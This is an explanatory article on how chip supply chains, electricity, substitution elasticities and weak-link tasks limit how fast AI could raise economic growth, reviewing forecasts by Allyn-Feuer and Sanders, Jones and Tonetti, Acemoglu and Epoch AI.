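# How chips, factories and electricity limit the speed at which AI can raise economic output

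## How growth models connect chips and electricity to economic output

Artificial intelligence runs on specialised chips, which need electricity. Few factories can make the most advanced chips, and a new data centre may wait years for a grid connection. How fast AI can raise economic output therefore depends partly on how fast companies can add chips and power. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how tightly this limits transformative AI, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work or change the economy's growth rate as much as the industrial revolution did. Expectations for its effect on growth vary widely. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes one scenario in which AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030 and another in which growth reaches 15% a year, without assigning a probability to either.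 Some growth models produce growth above 30% a year.

### Growth rates and doubling times

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year for final use, and economic growth is its yearly rise after inflation. Small differences in the growth rate compound into large differences in output. Output doubles in 35 years at 2% annual growth and in about 2.6 years at 30%. A decade at 30% brings as much growth as 130 years at 2%. Growth in the United States has stayed near 2% a year for a century and a half, as Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, and neither electricity nor the internet changed that rate much.

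Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, define explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by at least 30%. Measuring from the previous peak excludes a quick rebound after a disaster. Growth is accelerating when its rate keeps rising, whatever level it starts from. In one simulation by Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, growth gradually rises to 2.5% a year by 2075, which is accelerating but far below the 30% threshold.

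The literature often does not distinguish explosive growth from accelerating growth. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) call any growth faster than exponential "explosive". In some models of this kind, the growth rate rises so quickly that output becomes infinite at a finite date, which is physically impossible. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2020) treat such results as a path that an economy might roughly follow for some time, until land, energy or some other input runs short.

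### What happens when one input becomes plentiful

A production function is a formula that gives output from inputs. The simplest kind has two inputs, labour and capital, where capital means machines and buildings and so includes chips and data centres. Workers receive about 60% of income today (the labour share), on the figure that Korinek and colleagues use, and the owners of capital receive the rest (the capital share). In a competitive market each input earns what its last unit adds to output, so as a rule of thumb, 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%, and 1% more capital raises it by about 0.4%. Any growth that the two inputs don't explain is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Better methods and new ideas raise TFP.

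The rule of thumb works for small changes but fails when one input grows a hundredfold and the other does not. AI could increase the supply of machine work that much. The effect on output then depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. It is the percentage by which buyers increase their relative use of an input when its relative price falls by 1%.

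Take an economy that makes 1 unit of output from 1 unit of machine work and 1 unit of human work, with income split evenly between them. Let machine work rise to 100 while human work stays at 1. With M for machine work, H for human work and σ for the elasticity, the standard formula for output Y is

Y = (½M^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

At an elasticity of exactly 1 it turns into the square root of M × H. The results differ a great deal:

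| Elasticity of substitution | Output (was 1) | Machines' share of income (was 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 50% |
| 2 | 30 | 91% |
| Unlimited | 50.5 | 99% |

Below an elasticity of 1, the price of the plentiful input falls faster than its quantity grows. At 0.5, output can never reach 2 however much machine work there is, because human work has become a weak link, an input that limits the total because others cannot replace it. Trammell and Korinek give food as a historical case. When food was scarce, people spent much of their income on it, and that share fell as food became plentiful. By contrast, people spent more of their income on factory goods as these became abundant, because they easily replaced handmade ones.

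Trammell and Korinek (2023), in the rewritten *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, put the elasticity of substitution between today's capital and labour at no more than 1. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5 between tasks, but acknowledge that published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Those estimates come from decades when machines could not do most human work, so they are an unreliable guide to an economy in which machines can.

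### Why machines that do people's work could change growth

Investment can produce more machines but not more people. If the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is below 1, an economy that keeps adding machines eventually has too few workers to use them, and output per person then grows only as fast as technology makes each worker more productive. That rate has been about 2% a year in the developed world. If AI could do the workers' jobs, output could pay for more machines, which would do more of the work and produce more output, and a shortage of people would not slow this growth.

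The *Catchup growth technical note*, from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, gives a simple formula for growth when machines can do all the work. The growth rate equals the share of output invested, times the yearly output of one dollar's worth of machines, minus the fraction of machines that wears out each year. An economy that invests 20% of its output, needs two dollars of machinery for each dollar of yearly output, and loses 5% of its machines to wear each year would grow at 5% a year. To grow at 30% with the same investment share and wear, it would need each dollar of machinery to yield $1.75 of output a year. Even with full automation, then, explosive growth requires machines that are cheap relative to what they produce.

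Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that a digital worker, the amount of running AI that does the work of one person, would require roughly $15,000 of hardware. They base this on 2023 AI hardware prices and the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 operations a second, and they assume that AI software matches the brain's efficiency. In their model, an economy that can add digital workers at this price grows by more than 30% a year if it invests at least a fifth of its output, even with no technological progress.

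The result is sensitive to the hardware price. An Nvidia H100 chip performs around 10^15 operations a second and costs about $30,000, according to *GATE* (2025), a paper by the research group Epoch AI that models AI and the economy. At that price, the investment required by Erdil and Besiroglu's condition rises from 20% of output to about 32%. The price per operation has fallen since then, which lowers the required investment. A more serious difficulty is that Erdil and Besiroglu hold the price constant however many chips the economy orders. In *GATE*, the price is roughly constant only for small purchases and climbs steeply when the whole world tries to buy more at once, because the supply chain cannot expand that fast. Economists call the extra cost of expanding quickly an adjustment cost.

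Investment cannot produce natural resources such as land, which earn less than 5% of income. Trammell and Korinek calculate how much such a small share would slow growth in a fully automated economy. In their formula, TFP growth of 1% a year supports output growth of about 1.5% when capital earns a third of income, and of 20% when machines earn 95% and land the remaining 5%. This assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between land and everything else. With a lower elasticity, land's share would keep rising and growth would eventually stop. They doubt that this limit is near, since humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. Chips and power stations are an intermediate case because investment can produce them, unlike land, but only slowly and through very few suppliers.

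### From the lithography machine to the finished task

The supply chain begins with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) tools, machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them. TSMC in Taiwan uses EUV tools to produce logic wafers, silicon discs carrying the processors that do the calculating. TSMC is a foundry, meaning it makes chips to other companies' designs, and nearly all advanced AI chips pass through its plants. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that feeds data to the processors. TSMC then joins processors and memory into a single AI chip, a step called advanced packaging, using its own version, CoWoS.

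Output grows only as fast as the slowest of these steps, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) stresses. The slowest step changes over time. It was packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, and then memory, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). By May 2026, the think tank CNAS judged in *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) that chip production had become a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing, because new manufacturing capacity takes years to build.

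Finished chips go into a data centre, where each one draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven. The data centre needs a grid connection, which can take more than five years to get in the United States and Europe, as Morstyn, Zhou and Whitfield report in *Multiscale Grid Intelligence to Fight AI Data Centre Grid Defection*. The chips need power to run AI models, which add to output by doing tasks.

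As a formula, the calculation available for AI work at any moment is a product:

number of chips × speed per chip × software efficiency × share of time in use.

The first two factors give compute, the number of operations the chips can perform per second or per year. Multiplying compute by the efficiency of the software gives effective compute. For example, a thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second and are busy half the time deliver 5 × 10^17 operations a second. If a new algorithm gets the same result with half as many operations, the chips' effective compute doubles to the equivalent of 10^18 operations a second with the old algorithm.

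Doubling any one factor doubles effective compute, but only some of the factors depend on factories. Adding chips requires factories, and so does most improvement in speed, since a faster design helps only once a factory has made it. Better software works immediately on every chip already installed, and this difference is central to *GATE*. The studies cited there find that the computation needed to train a model to a given standard halves every 9 to 16 months. Effective compute is still a simplification. It combines every kind of software progress into a single number and leaves out the supply of data, as Epoch AI acknowledges in the same paper. The share of time that chips are in use depends on demand, scheduling and, above all for a new site, electricity, because a chip waiting for a grid connection contributes nothing.

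Companies divide effective compute between training, the calculation that creates a model, and inference, the calculation that runs it to do work. Training is a fixed cost because the owner can copy a finished model onto any number of chips without training it again, while every task adds to the cost of inference. In *GATE*, more training widens the range of tasks that AI can do, while more inference mainly raises the number of digital workers doing them. One can partly substitute for the other, since a model that calculates for longer on a hard problem can perform like a larger model. In an example from the paper, a hundredfold increase in inference replaces a tenfold increase in training. This substitution works only over a few factors of ten, beyond which further gains require a larger training run.

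The size of the digital workforce is the compute set aside for inference divided by the compute needed to do one person's work. If that requirement halves, the workforce doubles with no new chips.

### Three questions and four views

Arguments about whether chips and power will hold back growth often conflate three questions, which can have very different answers: how fast compute can grow, how much work a unit of compute can do, and how much that work adds to output. Factories and grid connections determine how fast compute can grow. The work done per unit depends on software and on how well the hardware suits the job. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which compute grew 2.6-fold. How much the work adds to output depends on the elasticity of substitution. In the two-input example, a hundredfold increase in machine work raised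 output by anywhere from nothing to fiftyfold.

Four views of the physical limits differ in emphasis. In the most restrictive, companies cannot build chip factories and power supplies fast enough, so compute stays too scarce for AI to transform the economy soon. Jones and Tonetti argue that the main obstacle is the tasks people still perform, which remain weak links even when computing is very cheap. In *GATE*, the prospect of automating work attracts so much investment that the economy overcomes the limits, though it incurs adjustment costs along the way. Davidson and colleagues study feedback between kinds of research, in which AI improves both software and chips, these improvements speed up further research, and higher output funds more of it. They ask when this feedback is strong enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

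## The view that chips and power cannot be scaled up in time

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) defends this view in detail and puts the chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043 at 0.4%. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with a range of abilities as broad as a person's. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, a semiconductor physicist by training, was an engineer at OpenAI. They wrote the paper for an essay contest held by the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), whose judges put the chance between about 10% and 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think such AI is possible, and rather likely by 2100, but argue that twenty years is too short to invent it and build everything it would run on.

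### A high bar and ten conditions

The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders read this strictly, requiring that the systems be at work across the economy by 2043 and that an hour of their work cost no more than $25, including any robot body the job needs and a share of the cost of training. About 90% of the world's workers earned less than $25 an hour in 2023. Software that drove every car and lorry would not qualify, nor would an AI that wrote best-selling books but needed enormous computers to run. This standard is much higher than the usual one for transformative AI, so an economy could grow very fast without meeting it.

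The authors split the outcome into ten conditions. They estimate the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns jobs faster than people do | 40% |
| Running an AI worker costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Industry makes cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Industry builds enough chips and power plants | 46% |
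| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| A pandemic does not derail progress | 90% |
| A depression does not derail progress | 95% |

The product of these probabilities is 0.4%. The $25 condition and the one on chips and power plants reflect physical limits on computing. If both were certain to be met, the product would be 5.4%, so together they reduce the probability by a factor of about 14. Robots are a physical limit too. The paper estimates that a workforce of AIs doing a tenth of the world's jobs might need 40 million new robots a year, if each robot lasts 20,000 working hours.

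### From the brain to an hourly cost

The $25 condition starts from an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, had counted about 10^15 synapses (the junctions between nerve cells), each firing about once a second, and assumed one operation per firing. Joseph Carlsmith's methods gave estimates from 10^15 to 10^21 operations a second. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue for the top of his range. They cite an experiment in which Beniaguev and colleagues needed an artificial network of about 1,000 units to reproduce the signals of a single nerve cell, so they multiply Cotra's estimate by 1,000. They multiply it by another 100 because a nerve cell can fire about 100 times a second and, they argue, computes whether or not it fires. The result is between 10^20 and 10^21 operations a second.

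The authors assume that an H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour. Matching the brain's computation would therefore have cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour in 2023, at least 10,000 times the $25 limit. They say the cost would have to fall at least 100,000-fold to leave room for training and robots within that limit. Erdil and Besiroglu describe a digital worker that needs 10^15 operations a second, which one H100 could supply for $2.50 an hour. Nearly all of the gap between the two costs comes from different estimates of how much computation the brain does.

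Better chips could close only part of the gap. Between the A100 of 2020 and the H100 of 2023, Nvidia's chips gained about 27% a year in operations per dollar. Another fifteen years at that rate would bring a 38-fold improvement. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 98% chance of at least a tenfold gain and a 48% chance of at least a hundredfold gain. They consider electricity the harder problem. An AI needing 10^21 operations a second would use about $100,000 of electricity an hour on H100s, and physics sets a minimum on the energy a transistor needs to switch. A hundred million AIs drawing a gigawatt each would consume about as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. They conclude that if AI matches the cost of human labor by 2043, the reason will almost certainly be that it needs far less computation than a brain.

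They do not claim to know how much less, so they divide the possibilities into ten bands, from a hundred-thousandth of a brain or less to 100,000 brains or more, and give each band a 10% chance. With chips a hundred times better, for instance, only the lowest two bands bring the cost safely under $25. Combining the bands with the odds of each improvement in chips gives a 16% chance of a cost under $25. This counts combinations that land almost exactly on $25 as failures; counting them as successes would raise the result to about 26%.

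### The wafers and power plants required

The next step takes cheap AI as given and considers how much hardware it would need. A tenth of the world's paid work is about a trillion hours a year, the work of 500 million people. If each AI worker is busy half the time, that takes about 250 million of them. The authors assume that each needs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and that the economy also needs the equivalent of 1,000 full training runs a year. They calculate the requirement twice, for the H100 and for an imagined chip of 2038 with 100 times its computing power and energy efficiency:

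| | Training, low | Training, high | Running, low | Running, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 100 million | 5 trillion | 2 billion | 200 billion |
| Wafers of H100s | 2 million | 100 billion | 30 million | 3 billion |
| One-gigawatt power plants | 200 | 10 million | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| 2038 chips | 1 million | 50 billion | 20 million | 2 billion |
| Wafers of 2038 chips | 20,000 | 1 billion | 300,000 | 30 million |
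| One-gigawatt power plants | 2 | 100,000 | 30 | 3,000 |

(Elsewhere in the paper the last training figure is 10,000 plants, but 50 billion chips at the assumed 2 kilowatts each do need 100,000.)

For comparison, the authors put total US electricity supply at about 500 gigawatts. They estimate that Nvidia's AI chips took about 20,000 wafers a year in early 2023, out of about 2 million produced worldwide with the most advanced processes. Spread over five years, the 2038 requirement ranges from 70,000 to 200 million wafers a year. They estimate that a large factory makes about 500,000 wafers a year, so the low end would require a fraction of one factory and the high end about 400 factories.

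Each chip factory takes three to five years to build. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that money cannot shorten this time by much, and cite the chip shortage of 2020 to 2023 as evidence. The shortage cost carmakers an estimated $210 billion of revenue in 2021 alone. Suppliers still needed about three years to catch up, even though cars use only about a tenth of the world's chips, and mostly older types. A power plant that burns fuel takes about four years to construct, and a nuclear plant takes about a decade from planning to grid connection.

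To turn this into a probability, they treat seven levels of need, from under 100,000 wafers to more than a billion, as equally likely and match each with a number of power plants. They give industry an 86% chance of supplying a million wafers and ten plants, 34% for 10 million wafers and 100 plants, and 3% for 100 million wafers and 1,000 plants. Averaged over the seven levels, the chance that industry supplies enough is 46%.

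### Whether the steps exaggerate the difficulty

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Critics say such forecasts commit the multiple-stage fallacy, in which the forecaster gives each stage a middling probability without properly imagining that all the earlier stages have succeeded, and overlooks other routes to the same end. Success in one stage can also make another easier. For example, a more efficient algorithm lowers the hourly cost and the number of wafers and power plants needed.

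The authors reply that their steps assume no particular algorithm and so cover many routes, and that their probabilities already account for success at earlier steps. In a world on course for transformative AGI, they expect companies to build factories and power plants far faster than today. They also expect war and regulation to be more likely, because rival states and displaced workers would feel threatened.

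For the physical steps, this reply is only partly convincing. A billion wafers hold 50 billion chips. If a 2038 chip cost $2.50 an hour to run, as the H100 does in their calculation, those chips would add more than $1,000 to the cost of each of the trillion hours of work. The $25 condition already rules that out, along with 100 million wafers, which would add about $110 an hour. Removing the three highest levels of need raises the probability of building enough chips and power from 46% to 79%, but it raises the overall forecast only from 0.4% to 0.7%.

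The estimate of the brain's computing power matters more. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders take the hundreds of proteins in a synapse as a sign of complex computation, but the proteins may serve growth, repair or other functions instead. Their figure also fits poorly with what AI can already do. It implies that an H100 has at most a hundred-thousandth of a brain's computing power, yet a modest number of these chips can run a model that writes working software. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answer that they do not expect AI to copy the brain, any more than aircraft copy birds, and that their ten bands allow for an AI that needs very little computing power. But the bands are still centred on 10^20 to 10^21. Moving the centre to between 10^15 and 10^16, near Cotra's figure, would raise the probability of the $25 condition from 16% to about 66% under the same method. With both corrections, the overall forecast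 is close to 3%. It remains that low mostly because of the conditions on algorithms, learning, robots and politics.

Another objection is that AI would help to build its own factories and power plants well before it met such a high bar. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think this help would come too late, because even an expensive AGI depends on many of the same steps and so would probably appear near the end of the period. They expect the first AGIs to be about as able as people or somewhat better, and thousands of able people have already worked on these problems for decades. They do allow for some acceleration, giving a 5% chance that industry could supply a billion wafers, which would take growth of 85% a year for fifteen years. Their argument depends heavily on timing, though, because an AI that could do useful engineering by the late 2020s would have about fifteen years to help.

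### Running costs since 2023

AI has become cheaper much faster than the forecast allowed for. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of performance, across five tests of mathematics, science and games, has fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. At that pace, a 100,000-fold reduction would take about four and a half years. This does not show that the $25 condition will hold, because the estimate covers only things AI can already do, and nobody knows what the first AI able to do nearly every job would cost to run.

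Newer chips have contributed more than their arithmetic speed suggests. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports Nvidia's measurements that one GB300 chip ran 57.5 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) at once, against 1.4 on the older H200, and that the gain per unit of electricity was about 24-fold. These are the seller's figures for one kind of work, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that performance in running models can improve much more than operations per second. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based their expectations for chips on operations per dollar and per watt, so they would have missed this kind of gain.

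AI is already far cheaper than people for the tasks it can handle. The blogger caseymilkweed, in *Compute as People*, reports that models did the tasks they could complete reliably for less than 10% of a software engineer's cost. The same author roughly estimates that half an hour on an H100 replaces an hour of expert work. At $2.50 an hour for the chip, that is $1.25, a twentieth of the $25 target. But the comparison covers only tasks that models already solve. Cost is no longer the main obstacle where AI works well, and it matters less than how much of the world's work AI can do reliably. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had already named cheap but uneven AGI as one of the outcomes that would fall short of their bar.

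The stock of chips has grown quickly too. By January 2026 the world had the equivalent of 15 million H100s, which needed more than 10 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI data in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Running a tenth of the world's work would take about 130 times that many, or 2 billion H100s, by the low estimate. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, while Bogaart and colleagues estimate that new additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year. If the stock grew 2.5-fold a year, it would pass 2 billion around 2031 and the high estimate of 200 billion around 2036.

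That calculation assumes that factories and power supplies keep pace for a decade, which the authors doubt. Newer evidence supports them on one point. In 2023 they thought chipmakers could raise the output of Nvidia's AI chips about a hundredfold by taking capacity away from phones and laptops. Epoch AI estimates that by 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips were already using over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, and about 12% of its advanced logic production. Switching factories from other products could now raise logic output for AI chips about eightfold, but would hardly increase the supply of memory and packaging.

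### How many workers a stock of chips supports

The number of AI workers that a stock of chips can run depends heavily on how much computation each worker needs. In January 2026 the stock was equivalent to 15 million H100s. At 10^15 useful operations per second per chip, it could perform 1.5 × 10^22 operations per second. The table below gives the number of workers this would support under five different requirements per worker. Chips can also run day and night, so an AI that runs all 168 hours of the week works as many hours as 4.2 full-time employees working about 40 hours each.

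| Operations a second per worker | Where the figure comes from | Running at once | Equivalent full-time employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | The brain estimate used by Erdil and Besiroglu | 15 million | 63 million |
| 10^16 | The most that $25 an hour bought in 2023 | 1.5 million | 6.3 million |
| 10^18 | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, high estimate for affordable AI | 15,000 | 63,000 |
| 10^20 | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, low estimate for the brain | 150 | 630 |
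| 10^21 | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, high estimate for the brain | 15 | 63 |

The figures in the first and last rows differ by a factor of about a million, so the same chips could replace the workforce of a large country or of a small office. The example also assumes that every chip runs models, but companies use many chips for training and research. If half the chips did other work, every figure would halve, which is a trivial change compared with the difference between the rows.

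Published estimates vary less because most of them start from models that already exist. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, estimated that OpenAI alone could run tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted in *Counting AGIs*, had earlier guessed that the first AGI might run as perhaps 100 million human equivalents. Some forecasts include speed as well as numbers. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written for a scenario of rapid progress, one company runs a million AIs at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its compute by the end of 2027.

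The most recent estimate, in Li and Bye's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026), covers chips that companies have yet to install. Li and Bye treat memory as the scarcest component. They use the amount shipped between 2025 and 2027 to calculate how many GB300-class chips manufacturers could make, then multiply by the number of agents each chip can run. According to Epoch AI's summary of the full study, those chips could run 33 to 171 million agents at once with the most capable models, matching the working hours of about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents and match the hours of 8 billion employees.

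Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's target for 2043, the work of 500 million people, falls inside the range for the most capable models. Chips made by the end of 2027 might therefore provide enough hours for a tenth of the world's work. But Li and Bye count hours of running time, and an agent may produce more or less in an hour than a person does. They also warn that delays in building data centres could leave some of the chips idle.

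Buyers would also have to want that much AI work. Li and Bye treat demand as the main uncertainty and consider a glut of agents possible. So far, though, demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, according to *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026).

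## The view that cheap computing leaves most of the economy's limits in place

Even if chips and electricity became free, output might rise slowly, because production needs many things besides computing. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, took this argument from the economist William Baumol, who noticed that nursing, teaching and similar work takes about as many hours as it did generations ago, while factories need fewer and fewer hours to make the same goods. Employers in the slow-improving jobs must still offer competitive wages, so their services become more expensive relative to factory goods and take up a growing share of spending. Economists call this the cost disease. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

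In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, each worker can produce one unit of goods or one unit of care, and people want one unit of care with every unit of goods. Fifty workers make goods, fifty provide care, and the economy produces 50 pairs. If workers who make goods become nine times as productive, ten of them can make 90 units while the other 90 people provide care, so output rises to 90 pairs. If making goods requires no workers at all, all 100 can provide care and output reaches 100 pairs, double the original level. After that, output can grow only as fast as care workers become more productive.

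Aghion and his co-authors divided the economy into a long list of tasks instead of goods and care, and machines take over a growing share of those tasks. In their model, growth can explode if AI automates all production and research. Essential tasks that people still do can hold growth back.

Proponents of this view often cite computers. Jones points out that a desktop machine has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix quickly, but a person has had to decide which matrix was worth inverting. According to Jones and Tonetti, computers' share of American income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0%, because computer prices fell faster than the quantity of computers grew. An elasticity of substitution below 1 would produce this pattern. However,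 the data come from a 2024 release, so they miss most of the spending on AI data centres.

### How much output rises when a task becomes free

Jones and Tonetti calculate the gain from an unlimited supply of one input. Let F stand for the tasks that become free, R for all the others, and σ for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is below 1. Output Y follows the formula given earlier for machine work and human work, with weights a and b in place of equal ones:

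Y^ρ = aF^ρ + bR^ρ, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Because σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so F^ρ shrinks to zero as F grows without limit. Output then equals b^(1/ρ) × R. If the free tasks used to earn a share s of income, the others earned 1 − s, which in a competitive market equals b(R/Y)^ρ. Dividing new output by old output gives

new output ÷ old output = (1 − s)^(1/ρ) = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ)).

The gain depends on only two numbers, the income share of the free tasks and the elasticity:

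| Income share of the tasks that become free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| 33% | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 16 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 10,000 |

Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited free software would therefore give the country a one-time gain of about 2%. With an elasticity of 0.8, the gain would be about 8%.

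Jones and Tonetti also consider AI that does all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely on a computer, which they assume earns a third of income. At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, the formula shows that making this work free raises output by 19%, though they print 18%. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the published version of Jones's essay also gives 19%, but for AI that replaces half of all inputs. The formula gives that result at an elasticity of 0.2, the value in a later version of Jones and Tonetti's paper that Peter McCluskey discusses on his blog, Bayesian Investor.

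The gain grows as more tasks become free. With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula becomes 1/(1 − s), which also describes a job that people do one step at a time. If a job takes 100 hours and AI eliminates 10 of them, output per hour rises by 11%. If AI has already eliminated 80 hours, eliminating 10 of the remaining 20 doubles it. Most of the benefit therefore comes from automating the last few tasks.

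Most of the gain from expanding a single input also arrives long before its supply is unlimited. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and the input earns 3% of income, roughly the share of computers, a tenfold increase in computing raises output by 2.8%, and an unlimited increase raises it by 3.1%. If computers could do only a fixed set of tasks, a shortage of chips would therefore reduce output very little. The shortage matters much more if additional computing lets AI take on new tasks.

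The formula probably understates the effect of automating cognitive work, because it holds everything else constant, including the number of people doing other jobs. Suppose cognitive work, other human work and machines each earn a third of income. If AI took over the cognitive work and the displaced workers moved into the other jobs, doubling the workforce there and doing the work as well as existing workers, output would rise by 48% instead of 19%. Retraining that many people would take years, and many office workers would make poor electricians, but the gain could still be well above 19% with the same elasticity.

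The elasticity matters even more. Jones and Tonetti base their estimate of 0.3 on studies of how easily machines replace workers. One review of such studies arrived at 0.3, and two recent papers found values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these values as upper limits because they include the effect of companies moving tasks from workers to machines, which makes substitution look easier than it is between the tasks themselves. Their argument is reasonable, but it leaves a wide range of possible gains. Free cognitive work would raise output by 11% at an elasticity of 0.2 and by 50% at 0.5.

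### A low estimate for the next ten years

The economist Daron Acemoglu reached one of the lowest estimates in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by multiplying three numbers. He took about 20% of tasks to be within AI's reach, weighted by the wages people earn for them. He expected companies to find it profitable to automate 23% of these within ten years, and to save an average of 14.4% of the cost of each. The product is

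0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066,

so TFP would be about 0.66% higher after ten years, or less than 0.1 percentage points of growth a year.

Acemoglu's estimate is low because he expects AI to take over less than 5% of tasks and to save little on each. When costs fall only slightly, the gain is close to the share of tasks times the saving on each, however easily tasks can substitute for one another, so weak links have little to do with this result.

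The 23% is the most doubtful of the three numbers. It comes from a study of computer vision, in which companies often had to pay for a separate system for each use. A general-purpose model spreads its development cost over many tasks, and the cost of running AI has fallen rapidly since 2023. If companies automated every task within AI's reach at the same average saving, TFP would rise by about 2.9% over the decade, or 0.3 points a year. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Bunel (2024) changed several of Acemoglu's choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year. Even that would raise American growth only from about 2% to 2.7%.

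### What automation has contributed since 1950

Acemoglu's calculation covers only ten years and leaves out AI's effect on research. Jones and Tonetti look further ahead and include that effect in a model fitted to American data from 1950 onwards.

In their model, production consists of many tasks, all of them essential. Companies give each task to a machine or a worker, whichever is cheaper. A company therefore automates a task when the machine's cost falls to the worker's, so it saves nothing at first. The benefit comes later, because the machine improves much faster than the worker would have.

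Government statistics track output, wages and capital, but not which tasks machines perform. Jones and Tonetti therefore asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks that each industry has always needed and that people could in principle do, and then to estimate how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

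The authors then split TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = general improvement + capital's income share × (machines' improvement − people's improvement).

General improvement includes people getting better at their tasks. For private business from 1950 to 2023, the equation is roughly 1.2% = −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, which accounts for nearly all of the growth. This is less surprising given that the statistics already adjust for rising education. A graduate without a computer probably writes essays no faster today than one did in 1950.

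Jones and Tonetti also estimate that at least 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared if companies had automated no new tasks after 1950 while machines kept improving at the same rate. The tasks that machines already did would have become extremely cheap, but the tasks that people still did would have limited total output. Better machines raised living standards mainly because companies kept finding new uses for them.

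These figures depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If the true rate of automation were half as high, the lower limit on machines' advantage would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. In the January 2026 version of the paper, which put the advantage at 5 points or more, Jones and Tonetti call this step the key "weak link" in their results.

### Simulated growth over the coming decades

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Society spends part of its output on research, which produces ideas. Ideas improve machines much faster than they improve people, so companies automate more tasks, output rises, and society can spend more on research. Jones calls this loop a flywheel. It slows because new ideas become harder to find as the stock of ideas grows, and because the tasks people still do limit output.

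The strength of the loop is the percentage by which output per person eventually rises, through better ideas and more automation, when total output rises by 1%. If the strength is below 1, each round of the loop adds less than the one before and growth settles at a steady rate, while above 1 growth keeps accelerating. In the March 2026 version, the history of private business implies a strength of 0.95. With population growth of 1% a year, growth in output per person would eventually reach 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19% a year. But growth would approach that rate so slowly that it would be only 2.5% a year in 2075.

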